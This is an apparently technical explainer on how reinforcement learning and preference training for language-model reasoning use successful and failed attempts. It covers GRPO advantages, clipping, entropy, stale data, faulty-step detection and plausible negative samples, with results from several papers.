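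Let $p$ be the chance of success, and let $g_S$ and $g_F$ be the average gradients of the log-probability for successes and failures. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples, so $p\,g_S = -(1-p)\,g_F$. On average, rewarding only the successes therefore moves the model in the same direction and by the same amount as penalising only the failures.

In the capital-city example, the model answers Canberra 25% of the time. Rewarding only that answer changes the raw scores, on average, by +0.1875 for Canberra, −0.15 for Sydney, −0.025 for Melbourne and −0.0125 for Perth. Penalising only the three wrong cities, each as often as the model names it, gives exactly the same average changes.

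Any difference between learning from successes and learning from failures must therefore come from something this average leaves out. Real updates use a handful of samples, take steps of finite size, and often reuse attempts from an older version of the model. An optimiser also rescales them. Most of the disagreements below depend on one of these four factors.

Since the baseline doesn't affect the average update, developers can choose the one that gives the least noisy estimate. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the known formula for this baseline, which is the average reward weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient. If successes and failures have gradients of equal size, the best baseline is $p$. Failures are often longer, which makes their gradients larger. If their squared size is double and $p$ is 0.25, the best baseline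 falls to 0.14. Using $p$ anyway adds little noise. With the same doubling, it raises the mean squared size of the update by at most 12.5%, whatever the value of $p$.

### A group of eight attempts

The success rate $p$ differs from prompt to prompt, so it has to be estimated. PPO trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. A variant called Dr. GRPO uses each attempt's reward minus that average as the advantage.

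Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The two successes total +1.5 and the six failures total −1.5. These totals always cancel, so each attempt with the rarer outcome gets a larger weight. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

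| Correct attempts out of eight | Each success | Each failure | Total in each direction | Total after GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight attempts, a lone failure on an easy problem is weighted seven times as heavily as each failure on a problem with one success. If every attempt fails, the average reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal. This is common on hard problems. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight attempts 66% of the time.

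Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so training pushes down the probability of a correct opening step in a failed solution along with that of the mistake. Positive and negative advantages balance across attempts rather than tokens. If the loss sums over tokens and failed attempts are longer, the total downward push is somewhat larger than the upward push.

Sampling is slow, so developers usually take several updates on each batch. PPO and GRPO allow for the change in the model by computing, for every token, the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. They then maximise

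$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, training stops raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a failed attempt once it has fallen by 20%.

### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the two kinds of signal separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from MATH, sampling eight attempts at each problem. One run used only the correct attempts, with a reward of +1, and another used only the incorrect ones, with a reward of −1. Runs with GRPO and PPO used both. They also tested a reweighted version of REINFORCE, in which a correct attempt counts for +0.1 and an incorrect one for −1.

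The table gives pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter model, estimated from 256 samples per problem. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Test | k | Before training | Successes only | Failures only | GRPO | PPO | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 63.2% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| MATH | 16 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
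| MATH | 256 | 96.9% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 16 | 22.2% | 21.7% | 29.3% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 29.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 1 | 41.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| AMC23 | 16 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

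Training on failures alone produced most of the gain in pass@1, even though no update directly raised the probability of a correct answer. Training on successes alone did about as well on a single attempt but narrowed the range of solutions the model could find over many attempts. The trained model's pass@k fell below the untrained model's by $k = 4$ on MATH and by $k = 16$ on the other two tests.

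With 256 attempts per problem, training only on failures mostly preserved the model's existing ability to solve problems. The trained model matched the original on MATH and AMC23. It led by two problems out of 30 on AIME 2025, so the results on MATH, a larger test, are better evidence.

Entropy followed the same order, staying close to the untrained model's under failures-only training, falling gradually under GRPO and PPO, and dropping quickly under successes-only training. The failures-only model also had fewer training problems on which all eight attempts were correct. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training on a problem stops once the model always solves it, because there are no failures left to train on.

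The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. On MATH, pass@1 reached 94.0% with failures-only training and 93.9% with GRPO, close to the 94.5% that the untrained model gets with the reasoning mode on. Successes-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The model evidently had the skill already, and penalising its short, wrong answers was enough to bring it out. A model without such a skill might gain much less, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics.

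The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The runs trained only on successes or only on failures used fewer samples per batch than GRPO and PPO and had no KL penalty, while GRPO and PPO had a small one. All the runs included a small entropy bonus.

The reweighted version gave the best overall balance. In the group of eight, its two successes add up to +0.2 and its six failures to −6, so the training signal is still overwhelmingly a penalty. It also avoided the decline that occurs after hundreds of updates when training only on failures. Slightly reinforcing successes apparently keeps training stable by directing enough of the probability removed from failures toward them.

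### The case that failures reduce diversity

Other researchers hold that penalties concentrate the model's output. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, derive an approximate rule for how one update of size $\eta$ changes the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t),\; A_t\,\chi_t\big)$$

Here $\chi_t$ is 1 for a token that still contributes to the update after clipping and 0 otherwise. Entropy falls when more likely tokens have higher advantages. As in the Sydney and Perth example, penalizing a likely token raises entropy and penalizing an unlikely one lowers it. Rewards have the opposite effect, raising entropy when the token is unlikely and lowering it when the token is likely.

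Xi and colleagues tested the rule by changing the clipping limits for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Relaxing the lower limit let training further reduce the probability of unlikely tokens in failed attempts, and accuracy dropped while entropy fell faster. Raising the upper limit let training learn from more of the unlikely tokens in successful attempts, which improved accuracy and counteracted the fall in entropy. This is direct evidence that some penalties reduce entropy, because changing the lower limit affected only the penalties.

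Fixed limits also constrain rare tokens more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 reaches a 20% limit when it rises to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Clipping therefore tends to block the rewards that would have spread probability more evenly across tokens. Xi and colleagues found that it excluded most of the unlikely tokens in successful attempts.

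*Anchored Policy Optimization* describes a loop in which positive and negative updates together narrow the range of paths a model samples. Rewarding one correct path makes the others less likely. Penalising an error then shifts most of the freed probability to whichever path already dominates. Once a valid alternative is rare enough, the model stops sampling it, so it earns no more rewards and cannot recover. The main evidence is that GRPO lowered the average pass@k of all three models tested, with $k$ at 16 or 256 depending on the test. The average fell from 55.1% to 43.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 71.9% to 70.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.0% to 76.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

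GRPO uses both successes and failures, so these figures cannot show which caused the loss. A baseline in the same paper, which follows Zhu and colleagues' negative reinforcement, gives better evidence. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached an average pass@k of 77.4%, slightly above both GRPO and the untrained model, with almost the same pass@1 as GRPO. Emphasizing penalties more did not harm diversity, at least on that model.

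*Anchored Policy Optimization* provides better evidence that the missing target matters, because it tests a remedy. When an attempt fails, the method lowers the probability of each of its tokens and raises the probabilities of the other tokens among the reference model's eight most likely at that position. Average pass@1 rose to 50.7% and pass@k to 78.1%. When the method did not raise the other tokens' probabilities, pass@1 was 48.9%.

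Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a third account in *SPS*, attributing the limits of GRPO to the squeezing effect. They trained models on sets of 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 questions and measured average pass@128 across five mathematics competitions. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO lowered the average from 40.0% to between 36.0% and 37.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, GRPO raised it from 34.7% to between 47.3% and 50.7%. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model started with a more concentrated distribution, which made the squeeze worse. That fits the softmax calculation, but their main experiments did not test leaving out only the failures or only the successes.

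Their remedy alternates GRPO with short imitation phases, in which the model trains on samples of its own earlier attempts, including failures, with a preference for unlikely ones. For the smaller model, average pass@128 rose to between 42.0% and 45.3%. The imitation phases used a learning rate a thousand times smaller than the reinforcement learning phases, so it's unclear how they could have changed the distribution much.

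The conditions of these studies differ in ways that account for part of the dispute.

| Study | Attempts used for training | Were failures isolated? | Measure of diversity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Fresh or nearly so | Yes, in separate runs | Entropy and pass@k up to 256 | Failures preserve diversity, successes reduce it |
| Xi and colleagues | Often reused or written by older versions | Partly, through the lower clipping limit | Entropy | Penalties on unlikely tokens reduce entropy |
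| *Anchored Policy Optimization* | Sampled during GRPO training | Only in one baseline | Entropy and pass@k | GRPO reduces diversity, but the failure-focused baseline does slightly better |
| Huo and colleagues | Sampled during GRPO training | No | Pass@128 | GRPO reduces it at 1.5 billion parameters and raises it at 7 billion |

Zhu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues can both be right, because the effect of penalties can depend on which attempts a study penalizes. Fresh mistakes consist mostly of likely tokens, so penalizing them can spread probability out, while older attempts contain more unlikely tokens, so penalizing them can concentrate it. Like Zhu and colleagues, the other two papers show that GRPO can narrow a model's output, but neither shows that penalizing failures causes the narrowing.

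Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem in *R3L*. They argue that when failures dominate a group, the probability taken from them scatters over the whole vocabulary and entropy rises out of control. They worked on multi-step tasks with few successes, and gave the best attempts in each group a fixed advantage of 3. In the group of eight, the successes' advantages would then total +6 and the failures', on GRPO's scale, about −3.5. The softmax formula gives little reason to expect such scattering, since the rarest tokens gain the least probability, and the optimiser appears to be the cause.

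### Gradient mass and the role of Adam

The Meta study separates two choices that most methods change together. Decugis and colleagues write the advantage as $c(p)\,(r-b)$, where $c$ decides how much each problem counts and $b$ decides the balance between successes and failures. If each success has weight $w_S$ and each failure has weight $w_F$, the positive and negative gradient masses are

$$m_S = p\,w_S, \qquad m_F = (1-p)\,w_F$$

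For the group of eight, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, both masses are 0.1875. To change only the balance, the researchers divide every negative advantage by a constant $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, each failure in the group has an advantage of −0.5, so the failures total −3.0 and the successes total +1.5. When $\delta$ is above 1, failures count for less, and as $\delta$ grows, the method approaches training on successes alone.

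They varied $\delta$ for Qwen 2.5 7B on competitive programming problems. Entropy collapsed when successes outweighed failures and rose when failures outweighed successes, in line with Zhu and colleagues. But across the runs, models with higher entropy tended to produce less diverse outputs. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, pass@1 was 35.7% and pass@100 was 60.5% with $\delta = 0.5$, compared with 37.4% and 62.5% with equal masses.

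On AIME 2024, used to test whether the programming models could transfer to mathematics, the failure-biased model scored higher with one attempt (43.1% against 37.9%) and slightly lower with 100 (79.2% against 81.4%). These differences are close to the margin of error, but they don't support the idea that extra weight on failures reliably improves results at large $k$.

Changing $\delta$ changes only the size of the average update for a problem, not its direction, so the entropy results need an explanation. Decugis and colleagues attribute them to Adam, the optimiser used in nearly all language-model training. Most of the vocabulary never appears in a given batch, but every token that does appear slightly changes the scores of those that don't. Each success lowers an absent token's score and each failure raises it, in proportion to that token's own probability. These effects roughly cancel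 if the advantages add up to zero, but leave a small upward push if failures outweigh successes.

Under plain gradient descent this remainder is negligible, since a token with a probability of one in a hundred million gets a push of about that size. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a tiny but consistent gradient produces nearly as large a step as a big one. In the simplified case that the researchers analyse, every absent token moves by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the total advantage $\sum_i A_i$:

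$$\Delta w_j \approx -\eta\,\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\,\text{sign}(\bar h)$$

Here $w_j$ is the row of the output layer that produces token $j$'s score, and $\bar h$ is the average internal state that the layer receives. A failure bias therefore raises all the low-probability tokens in the vocabulary at once, including those from unrelated languages. This flattens the distribution without making any particular correct answer more likely. It also qualifies the squeezing effect, because the derivation of that effect assumes that score changes stay proportional to probability.

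The trained weights fit this account. In runs with unequal masses, the output-layer weights for more than 99.9% of the vocabulary moved in a common direction. With $\delta = 0.3$, the output layer accounted for about 97% of the total change in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with less than 10% when the masses were equal. The proof covers only a simplified version of Adam, and it predicts whether entropy rises or falls, but not by how much.

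The effect was much weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the output layer accounted for 4% of the change with a mild failure bias and 0.7% without one. At 7 billion parameters, the researchers set $\delta$ to 0.3 or 0.5, which multiplies the weight of failures by 3.3 or 2. At 32 billion, they set it to 0.8, which multiplies the weight by only 1.25. They reason that a small model's correct answers rely on a few brittle patterns, so reinforcing those answers leads to collapse sooner. In a larger model, correct answers are more trustworthy, and equal masses are the safest choice.

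Their own method, FADE, adjusts the balance during training:

$$\delta = \text{clip}\big(1 + \hat H - H^*,\; 0.3,\; 1\big)$$

Here $\hat H$ is a running average of the entropy and $H^*$ is a target of about half the starting entropy. Training begins with equal masses and adds weight to failures only when entropy falls below the target. If the target is 1.0 and entropy drops to 0.7, $\delta$ becomes 0.7 and failures count 1.43 times as much. When the researchers removed this adjustment, entropy collapsed.

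FADE also changes which problems get the most weight, which the paper separately links to diversity. Dr. GRPO gives the most weight to problems the model solves half the time. If most problems are harder than that, the easier ones improve faster, and pass@k gains little at large $k$. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a version with equal masses that gave the most weight to problems with a success rate of one third raised pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6 from 62.5% to 66.0%, and the full method reached 68.2%. At 32 billion parameters, shifting the weight towards harder problems did not help by itself, and FADE's lead over Dr. GRPO was 1.6 points.

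Some of the diversity lost in reinforcement learning may therefore have little to do with the balance of successes and failures. A method that gives little weight to hard problems will score poorly at large $k$ however it treats failures.

### Why stale failures destabilise training

An attempt is stale when an older version of the model wrote it. Staleness is hard to avoid at scale because developers take several updates on each batch and run sampling and training on separate machines, so attempts arrive late. Some systems also pause very long attempts and finish them with a newer model.

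Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train the same model on attempts of varying staleness. Training was stable with fresh attempts, but as the attempts got older, entropy fell faster, gradients became erratic, and training could suddenly collapse. Tokens from failed attempts outnumbered those from successful ones and contributed more to the loss, partly because the model wrote longer responses to difficult questions.

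When a model trains on stored attempts from an older version of itself, most of the damage comes from the failures. Training has no natural point at which it stops lowering the probability of a failed answer, and it keeps using stored failures after the model has almost stopped writing them. If the old model wrote a certain wrong answer 5% of the time and the current model writes it 0.05% of the time, training on a fixed store of old attempts penalises that answer 100 times as often as training on fresh samples would.

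Clipping offers only partial protection, because it doesn't limit the penalty for a token in a failed attempt if that token has become more likely since the model wrote it. If the token has become five times as likely, the ratio $\rho$ is 5 and the penalty is five times as strong.

Baselines also stop being neutral. The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged requires samples from the current model. With samples from an older model $\mu$, the update is

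$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

The last expectation is the SFT gradient for imitating everything the old model wrote. Subtracting it pushes the current model away from all of those outputs, including the correct ones, and a higher baseline makes the push stronger.

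Putting more weight on failures by raising the baseline can reduce diversity. Suppose the old model gave one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer the other 60%, for an average reward of 0.4. If we train a single softmax on these fixed proportions, with plain gradient steps, until it settles, a baseline of 0 gives the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time. With a baseline of 0.2, the split is 90% to 10%, and from 0.25 upwards the second correct answer disappears. The wrong answer disappears in every case, so in this example the extra weight on failures has no final benefit and makes the second correct answer rarer or removes it.

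In 2025, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues introduced Asymmetric REINFORCE, which sets the baseline below the average reward of the stored attempts. They proved that the policy improves when the baseline is set this way, and concluded that training on stale data should rely more on successes than on failures. In a group of eight attempts with two successes and six failures, lowering the baseline by 0.1 from the average of 0.25 gives each success +0.85 and each failure −0.15. The totals are +1.7 and −0.9, so training pulls the current model towards the old attempts overall while still pushing it away from the failures. Decugis and colleagues describe the method as adding a small amount to the baseline, which would favour failures slightly, but the protection against stale data depends on subtracting it.

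*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR) keeps the full penalty for failures that the model might still produce and fades it for the rest. A stored attempt $y$ gets the weight

$$w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ succeeded} \\ \min\!\big(1,\; \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\mu(y\mid x)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ failed} \end{cases}$$

Once the probability of the wrong answer in the earlier example has fallen from 5% to 0.05%, its penalty has a weight of 0.01, which exactly cancels the hundredfold excess. Capping the weight at 1 prevents a failure that has become more likely from receiving an enormous penalty. Successes keep their full weight even if the current model has become less likely to produce them, so training continues to raise their probability.

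The ratio covers the whole response, so for long responses the weight is very sensitive to small changes in token probabilities. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the response has only 0.004% of its old probability and its penalty nearly disappears. For long chains of reasoning, TOPR can therefore come close to training on successes alone after a modest change in the model.

Other methods act on whole batches or sequences. BAPO, by Xi and colleagues, adjusts the clipping limits at every update until successful tokens make up at least 40% of the loss. The upper limit can rise from 1.2 to 3.0, which lets in more low-probability tokens from successes, and the lower limit can rise from 0.6 to 0.9, which cuts off penalties sooner. Averaged over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% after SFT, 64.2% with GRPO and 66.7% with BAPO. A 32-billion-parameter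 model scored 81.3%, 81.7% and 83.5%. These scores are averages over single attempts, so they show better accuracy but not whether the model finds a wider range of solutions. Shi and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped failed sequences from the update when the current model had moved too far from the version that generated them.

Staleness alone cannot explain the falling entropy that Xi and colleagues observed. In Decugis and colleagues' programming experiments, giving failures more weight raised entropy even though the attempts could be up to 30 updates old. The two groups used different models and tasks, and changed the weight of failures in different ways. Dividing every negative advantage by $\delta$ strengthens the penalty on both likely and unlikely tokens, whereas relaxing the lower clipping limit mainly adds penalties on unlikely ones.

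## Choosing useful failures and finding the faulty step

Reinforcement learning with one score per attempt lowers the probability of every token in a failed attempt, even though most of its steps may be sound. With enough fresh samples, this partly corrects itself, because sound steps also appear in successful attempts and gain probability there. The correction is much weaker with a fixed dataset that has a few attempts per problem. Researchers have therefore tried to find the step that caused a failure and penalise only that one, to select failures that are more useful for training, and to reuse the sound parts of failed attempts.

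### Finding the first pit

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues looked for the faulty step in a failed solution by having the model continue the solution from each step. If the model can still reach the right answer after step 2 but almost never after step 3, the mistake is probably in step 3.

Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer from the end of step $i$. The advantage of a step is the change it causes:

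$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Setlur and colleagues allow five continuations and count a success if any of them is right. If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of counting a success is $Q = 1-(1-p)^5$.

Suppose a problem asks for the total price of two $80 coats after a 25% discount and then 10% tax. The right answer is $132. The table shows a failed solution, with success rates invented for this example.

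| Step | One continuation succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.60 | 0.990 | |
| 1. The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20 | 0.65 | 0.995 | +0.005 |
| 2. The sale price is $60 | 0.70 | 0.998 | +0.003 |
| 3. The tax is 10% of $80, which is $8 | 0.04 | 0.185 | −0.813 |
| 4. One coat costs $60 + $8 = $68 | 0.02 | 0.096 | −0.089 |
| 5. Two coats cost $136 | 0 | 0 | −0.096 |

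Step 3 calculates the tax on the wrong price. Steps 4 and 5 apply correct arithmetic to the wrong number, so penalising them would discourage the model from adding up a bill properly.

In practice the model's developers don't know these probabilities. Setlur and colleagues sampled five continuations from each step and recorded only whether any succeeded. The "first pit" is the first step with the lowest estimate, here the first step from which all five continuations fail. This method penalizes step 3 about 82% of the time and wrongly penalizes step 2 only 0.2% of the time. Otherwise it penalizes step 4 or 5.

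This test is less reliable on harder problems. If only 20% of continuations succeed after a sound step, all five fail 33% of the time. A pit is therefore a step after which the model failed in a few tries, and it may not contain a mistake.

### Building a pair around the faulty step

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *SELF-EXPLORE*. They sampled four continuations from each step and discarded a failed solution if they found no pit. From each remaining solution, they built a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). For the coat problem, the prompt would contain the question and steps 1 and 2. The rejected response would be step 3 alone, without steps 4 and 5, and the preferred response would be a complete correct continuation, which calculates the tax on $60 and ends at $132. Because steps 1 and 2 are in the prompt, the loss doesn't push their probability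 in either direction.

Hwang and colleagues compared this pair with three alternatives on DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems).

| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole failed solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Complete correct continuation | The pit and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
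| Next correct step only | The pit only | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Complete correct continuation | The pit only | 78.5% | 37.7% |

Penalising the steps after the pit lowered scores by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. Shortening the preferred response to a single step lowered them by 2.7 and 1.9 points, so part of the gain depends on what the model learns to write in place of the mistake. Sampling more continuations didn't help. A Mistral model scored 71.0% on GSM8K with four continuations per step and 70.1% with 32.

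Setlur and colleagues say they followed this scheme, but their written algorithm pairs a complete correct solution with the failed one cut off after the pit. The rejected text then includes steps 1 and 2, and the pushes on those steps cancel only where the correct solution starts the same way.

Their theory assumes that both responses in a pair share the same beginning. They proved that if the preferred step is chosen according to its advantage, DPO has the same best policy as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own samples with each step weighted by $e^{A_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.3$, their setting for GSM8K, the weights in the coat example are about 1.0 for steps 1 and 2, 0.07 for step 3, and just over 0.7 for steps 4 and 5. Every weight is positive, so step 3 loses probability only because other steps the model could have written at that point gain more.

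### What the eightfold figure measures

Setlur and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2 models. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. SFT used those solutions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) instead used up to four of the model's own correct solutions per problem, chosen from 100 samples. Per-step DPO added eight of the model's failed solutions per problem.

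RFT matched SFT trained on twice as many synthetic problems, and per-step DPO matched SFT trained on eight times as many. Training with failures therefore used problems about four times as efficiently as RFT. This comparison counts only the problems, not the sampling or the additional training.

The eightfold gain is in data efficiency, and the improvement in accuracy is smaller. With SFT, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. On those curves, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, while twice the data removes about 10% and 3%.

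RFT's twofold gain was largely due to the source of the solutions. The pretrained model already assigned a higher probability to solutions from its fine-tuned version than to those from GPT-4 and Gemini, so it could fit them with less memorisation. RFT beat SFT by more than 1% even with one solution per problem.

But adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it lowered accuracy. The checker tests only the final answer, so it accepts solutions with bad steps in them. In one example, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives another $45. The model's solution contains the claim that she needs $200 in total, never uses that figure, and still reaches the right answer of $5. RFT reinforces the useless step along with the rest.

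To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into correct solutions. RFT on the altered solutions produced a worse model than SFT had. Per-step DPO on that model's failures then raised accuracy by more than 6%. They also searched for pits in correct solutions and penalised steps like the one about $200, which lowered the error rate on MATH at every dataset size they tried.

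Standard DPO, which compares whole solutions, did not improve on SFT and got worse as the number of problems grew. Adjusting $\beta$ didn't fully prevent the decline. Setlur and colleagues attribute it to misplaced credit, since training on a pair raises the probability of every step in the correct solution, including useless ones, and lowers that of every step in the failed one. Adding problems adds more of these errors. Measurements of $Q$ fit this account. Per-step DPO raised the average chance of success after every step, while standard DPO raised it only at irrelevant steps. Pairing the solutions whose wording differed most helped standard DPO a little, but it still did worse than per-step DPO.

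How well the method works also depends on when SFT stops. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a small path-finding task, in which two paths leave a central point and the model must write the one that leads to a given end. Only the first move is difficult, because the model can copy the rest from the map. With SFT, the model tends to memorise the first move for each training map, so it has to guess on new ones. Per-step DPO sharply reduced the error on new maps when it started after 60 or 200 SFT updates, but not when it started after 580. By then the model had memorised the training maps so well that its continuations rarely failed, so sampling them could no longer identify the move it hadn't learned to work out.

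### Near misses

A failure also has to be worth learning from. Patrick Winston argued in 1970 that a program learns a concept best from near misses, examples that are almost right. Hamdan and Yuret tested this idea on multiple-choice questions in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025).

They trained two adapters for the same model, both with the ordinary SFT loss. One learned from correct answers and the other from wrong ones. The answer $a$ to a question $q$ gets the score

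$$s(a) = \log \pi^{+}(a\mid q) - \log \pi^{-}(a\mid q)$$

and the system picks the answer with the highest score. For example, one question asks what a flower can become, and the options include a fruit and a leaf. Suppose the first adapter gives both a log-probability of −2.0, while the second gives −2.6 to the fruit and −1.5 to the leaf. The fruit scores 0.6 and the leaf −0.5. Training never lowers the probability of a wrong answer directly. The subtraction does that when the system chooses.

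On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after SFT on correct answers and 81.2% with both adapters. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description, the scores were 83.2%, 84.7% and 96.3%. The results were similar when the untrained model replaced the first adapter, so most of the gain came from the wrong answers.

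Hamdan and Yuret report that during one phase of training, between about 64 and 256 examples, each wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as each correct one. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one.

Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by wrong answers to different science questions. Even unrelated text from HellaSwag raised accuracy to about 70%. After training on wrong options, the second adapter assigned higher probability to plausible wrong answers and lower probability to correct ones, though it had never seen a correct one during fine-tuning. The first adapter had barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong answers.

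Eight updates cannot teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and learned from the wrong answers to distinguish true answers from merely plausible ones. The second adapter could also have learned what wrong options in a test look like. This is a particular concern with HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings. The results also don't carry over directly to writing, because a system with two adapters can score given answers but can't easily generate its own.

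### Training a model to be plausibly wrong

On open-ended problems, there is no list of tempting wrong options. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write them. Their reward for a solution $y$ was

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{quality}}(y) + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{reasoning}}(y) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{reasoning}}(y) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \end{cases}$$

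A reward model supplied the quality score, and a language model judged the reasoning. The model being trained could therefore earn the most reward by writing a well-presented solution with a wrong answer. The format rule stopped it from earning the reward by leaving out the answer.

The researchers then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO and the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The target models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and two science tests.

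| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary failures | DPO with plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 39.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 24.5% | 24.0% | 24.8% |

Training on plausible failures beat training on ordinary ones by 0.8 to 4.4 points. The improvement over reinforcement learning alone was much smaller, at 0.2 to 0.6 points, though the abstract gives it as 2.03%. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others. For the larger Qwen model, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 14.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

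Ordinary failures contained mostly faulty logic, while the plausible ones contained mostly false facts or misapplied theorems inside a coherent argument. The researchers think the plausible failures force the model to make finer distinctions. But training on very similar pairs can make the preferred response less likely, as well as the rejected one.

The rejected solutions had to be wrong for DPO to help. In a separate experiment without prior reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.3% on the mathematics tests before DPO and 34.5% after DPO with plausible failures. When the reward no longer required a wrong answer, the average fell to 27.0%, because DPO was penalising good solutions.

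### Sound steps in long failed reasoning

Long reasoning often recovers from its first serious mistake, but the search for a first pit assumes that it doesn't. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to add the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly found 14 terms, but added 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which led to a total of 2,093. Later it added the terms one by one and got the right total, 2,107, but then returned to the faulty calculation and answered 2,093. Cutting this attempt off at the first mistake would discard the correct check.

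The researchers first measured how much a model can learn from such failures. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 19,000 long solutions with right answers, and another on the same number of solutions with wrong answers to the same problems. The first copy scored 52.8% on AIME 2024 and the second 41.7%, while the standard instruction-tuned version scored 10.0%. The failures were useful, but unlike the incorrect chains in *Learning from Mistakes*, they were clearly less useful than successes.

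Their method keeps the penalty on failures but softens it for sound steps:

1. Sample 32 solutions to each problem, and keep the problems that the model solves only some of the time.
2. Split every failed solution into steps.
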